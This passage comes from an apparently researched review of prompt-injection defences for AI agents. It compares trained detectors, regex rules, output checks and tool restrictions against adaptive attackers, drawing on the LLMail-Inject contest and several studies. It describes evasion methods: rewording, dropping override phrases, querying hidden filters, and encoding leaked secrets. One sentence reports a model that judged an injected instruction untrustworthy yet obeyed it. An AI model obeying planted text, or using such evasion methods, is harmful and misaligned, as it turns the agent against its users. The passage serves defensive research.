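The rates can be compared fairly within each column but not directly between the two, because the adaptive attacks ran on 40 scenarios that He and colleagues chose for being vulnerable without a defence. Both detectors stopped most of the fixed attacks, but PIGuard gave no protection against the adaptive ones. The attack success rate with PIGuard was higher than with no defence by about 4 runs in 240, which could easily be chance. The detectors' protection mostly disappeared even though the attacker had no score to follow.

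The largest public contest gives a somewhat better picture of trained detectors. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 participants sent 461,640 emails to a simulated email assistant, trying to make it send an email that the user hadn't asked for. The organisers explained how the defences worked. Participants couldn't see the assistant's reply, but they learned after each attempt which steps had succeeded.

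Text classifiers caught 60% to 68% of the attacks. A language model prompted to look for injections caught 99.4%, and participants needed five to six times as many attempts to beat it. Prompted language models also did much better than small trained detectors in the contract study.

Attacks that evaded the detectors were also much less likely than detected attacks to make the assistant send the email. About 29,000 different emails made it do so, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the defences. Wording innocuous enough to pass a filter is apparently less effective at manipulating the model, at least for the models in this contest.

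### Hand-written rules under attack

There appears to be no published adaptive test of a hand-weighted score by itself. The nearest evidence isn't encouraging.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that applied regular expressions first and then asked a language model to screen whatever they let through. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. An automated attacker, acting as the user, tried to extract three secrets from the system prompt. It sent ten prompts per round and built on the ones that worked best. It extracted most or all of the secrets by round 39, after at most 390 prompts.

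Any prompt that got through had to avoid every regular expression, so the patterns failed along with the language model behind them. A system prompt that simply told the model never to reveal credentials lasted until round 49. Each defence was run only once, so the order in which the two failed means little.

Munirathinam tested the detector that accepts synonyms for the words in known attacks. It resembles a hand-weighted score because it adds points for matching words and deducts them for gaps. It caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none after an attacker who knew its list of synonyms reworded them. The test is tiny and Munirathinam calls it preliminary, but the drop is too large to be noise.

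Nasr and colleagues also publish nine attacks that got past the four detectors. None tells the model to ignore, disregard or forget earlier instructions, so the five patterns from the contract study would have missed all nine. Four mention an assistant, which a broader score might count as a weak clue. But the program wrote these texts to get past trained detectors, and an attacker facing a hand-weighted score could probably leave that out.

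A hand-weighted score over wording would probably do no better than Prompt Guard against this kind of search, because the weights make no difference when no rule matches. It could still be useful against attackers who don't adapt, and Nasr and colleagues see the same value in trained detectors.

### Secret rules and fast changes

If a rule list is public, an attacker can test a planted text against it on their own computer without alerting anyone. They can also read the list to find out which words to avoid, whereas a neural network's weights don't show this directly. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined CASCADE's rule engine in its published code, and an attacker could do the same. The engine checks four versions of each text, including one in lower case and one with repeated characters compressed. This makes respelling less useful but doesn't help against new wording.

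However, an open-weight trained detector is about as exposed to this problem as a public rule list. Prompt Guard, PIGuard and the ProtectAI detectors are free to download, so an attacker can test texts against them offline too. An attacker with the weights can also calculate which changes lower the score fastest, which is impossible with a detector that only returns a verdict.

Keeping a detector private makes it harder to attack, but only until the attacker can query it. Google doesn't publish Model Armor, yet the search still succeeded in 90% of the scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lowd and Meek's spammers also used queries to evade a filter without knowing its weights.

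Operators can also make it riskier for attackers to query a live filter. Munirathinam assumes that attackers know a filter's code and thresholds but not the records each installation keeps, and built a component that remembers suspicious inputs from each source. In one test, ten inputs that scored just below the threshold led the filter to block a later, weaker input from the same source. This kind of memory could interrupt a search that needs 20 or more tries. It would not stop an attacker who tests on a private copy and sends only the finished text, or who spreads the tries over many accounts.

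The better argument for hand-written rules is that they can be updated faster. Someone who notices a new attack can write and install a pattern for it the same day, while the developer of a trained detector has to collect examples, retrain it and check that false alarms haven't increased.

Being able to update hand-written rules quickly helps only after somebody notices the attack, and one success may be all the attacker needs. A pattern written in a hurry can also match a lot of harmless text, so the operator still has to test it on ordinary inputs. Speed is also a stronger argument for hand-written features than for hand-set weights, since SpamAssassin's perceptron could refit its scores in seconds.

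An operator can also put fast rules in front of a slow detector. Abdelnabi and colleagues did something similar in the second phase of their contest, adding a blocklist that stopped sentences too close to attacks from the first phase. They set a separate similarity threshold for each sentence by generating paraphrases of the earlier attacks and measuring how far these strayed from the originals. They also installed a newer classifier and improved the prompt for the language model judge. The second phase produced fewer successful attacks, but it also had about a quarter as many submissions and several new defences at once, so the blocklist's contribution is unknown.

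### Checks on what the agent does

One of the defences that Deep and colleagues tested did not look at the attacker's text at all. Ordinary program code compared each of the model's responses with the system prompt and blocked any response that contained a piece of it. No secret got out in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000. The published total may count only one of the two set-ups that included this check.)

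This result is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Deep and colleagues measured leaks by searching the responses for the same secrets that the filter blocked, so the filter would have caught almost any leak that the measurement could detect. A response that encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. The automated attacker got no credit for such responses either, so it had no incentive to elicit them. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss encoded and reworded leaks. They don't report how often the filter blocked harmless responses.

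The idea behind the check is still sound. Attackers can ask for a secret in endless ways, so a list of suspicious phrases is never complete. But the secret is a string the operator already knows, and the attack fails unless that string reaches the attacker in some form. A rule can therefore look for the secret instead of particular wording in the request, and an argument that persuades the model has no effect on a comparison between two strings.

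Encoding is a weakness here because the attacker can decode the response, but many actions fail if their inputs are encoded. A bank payment, for example, needs the real account number in the tool call, so code can compare that number with a list of approved accounts just before the payment goes out. The result is the same whether the planted text is a polite note, a fake policy or a poem.

The published attacks fit this pattern. Of the nine that got past the detectors, eight contain the address the agent is meant to email, and the ninth identifies a file to delete. Calendar entries and messages are full of email addresses, so an input filter couldn't simply flag every one. But a rule that the agent may email only people the user has named or approved would stop an email to anyone else. In LLMail-Inject, the users only asked for summaries or information, so a rule against sending email during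 such requests would have blocked every successful attack.

A defence called Tool Filter has a language model select the tools that the user's task needs before the agent reads any outside text, and the agent can't use any others. In their DataFilter study, Wang and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's main fixed attack from 42.2% to 6.9%, while Prompt Guard reduced it to 25.9%. Some attacks probably remained possible because they needed the same tools as the user's task. With Tool Filter, the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 68.0% compared with 81.4%. Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their search because the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios, and they warn that these defences suit only a limited set of tasks.

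He and colleagues trained an agent to reason before each tool call about whether the call follows from the user's request, which an attacker can't reword. The average success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 32.1% to 2.9%, and the most effective of the six attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time. In some of the remaining failures, the model wrote that the planted instruction was untrustworthy but carried it out anyway. A check in code can't fail that way, but it can only judge requests that its author foresaw.

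Rules that restrict an agent's actions cover only the harms someone thought to define. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the account number has to come from the bill, and a forged bill will look like a real one, so a person has to approve the payment. If the attacker only wants the agent to write a misleading summary of a contract, there is no forbidden action to block.

### Combining unlike detectors

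An attack tuned to one detector may not work on another. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that reads the activations of the model it protects, then attacked it with full access to the model. They extended each attack with text that lowered the detector's score while the model still obeyed the planted instruction. They then ran the same altered attacks through a ProtectAI text classifier, with both detectors' thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate.

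| Detector | Recall, original attacks | Recall, altered attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation detector | 100% | 47.5% |
| ProtectAI | 62.5% | 60.0% |

The attack halved its target's recall and barely affected the other detector, ProtectAI. If the test had 40 attacks, the smallest number that fits these percentages, ProtectAI missed one more than before.

A filter that flags a text whenever either detector does would have a recall of at least 60% on the altered attacks, because ProtectAI alone catches that many. If the two detectors' misses were independent, recall would be 1 − 0.525 × 0.40 = 79%. The combined FPR could be as high as 10%, so keeping it at 5% would require raising both thresholds and losing some recall.

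But Wen and colleagues tuned the attack to only one of the two detectors. An attacker who knew about both would look for a text that passes both. Other encouraging results have the same limitation. Munirathinam reworked 20 attacks to evade a detector that looks for changes in writing style, and that detector's recall fell from 100% to zero. The complete filter, which also has regular expressions, the synonym detector and a trained classifier, caught all 20, but it caught only 14 without the classifier. On jailbreaks, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that swapping in synonyms got more prompts past a check that compares them with stored attacks, while the whole system's detection rate rose slightly or held steady.

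Combining defences can make an attacker's work much harder, but attackers can still succeed. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined, but they give no figures. In LLMail-Inject, one set of levels required participants to evade every defence at once, which significantly reduced their success. Deep and colleagues also ran all their defences together, without the output check. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something but none leaked a secret, whereas each defence they tested alone for longer eventually leaked most or all of the secrets.

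How much a second detector adds depends on whether the same change defeats both. A list of override phrases and Prompt Guard 2 are a poor pair. In the contract study, Prompt Guard 2 reacted mainly to the override phrase, so an attacker who drops the phrase evades the list and also removes most of what Prompt Guard 2 responds to. A text detector pairs better with a code check on payments, because rewording may get the planted text past the detector, but the agent still can't pay an account that isn't on the approved list.
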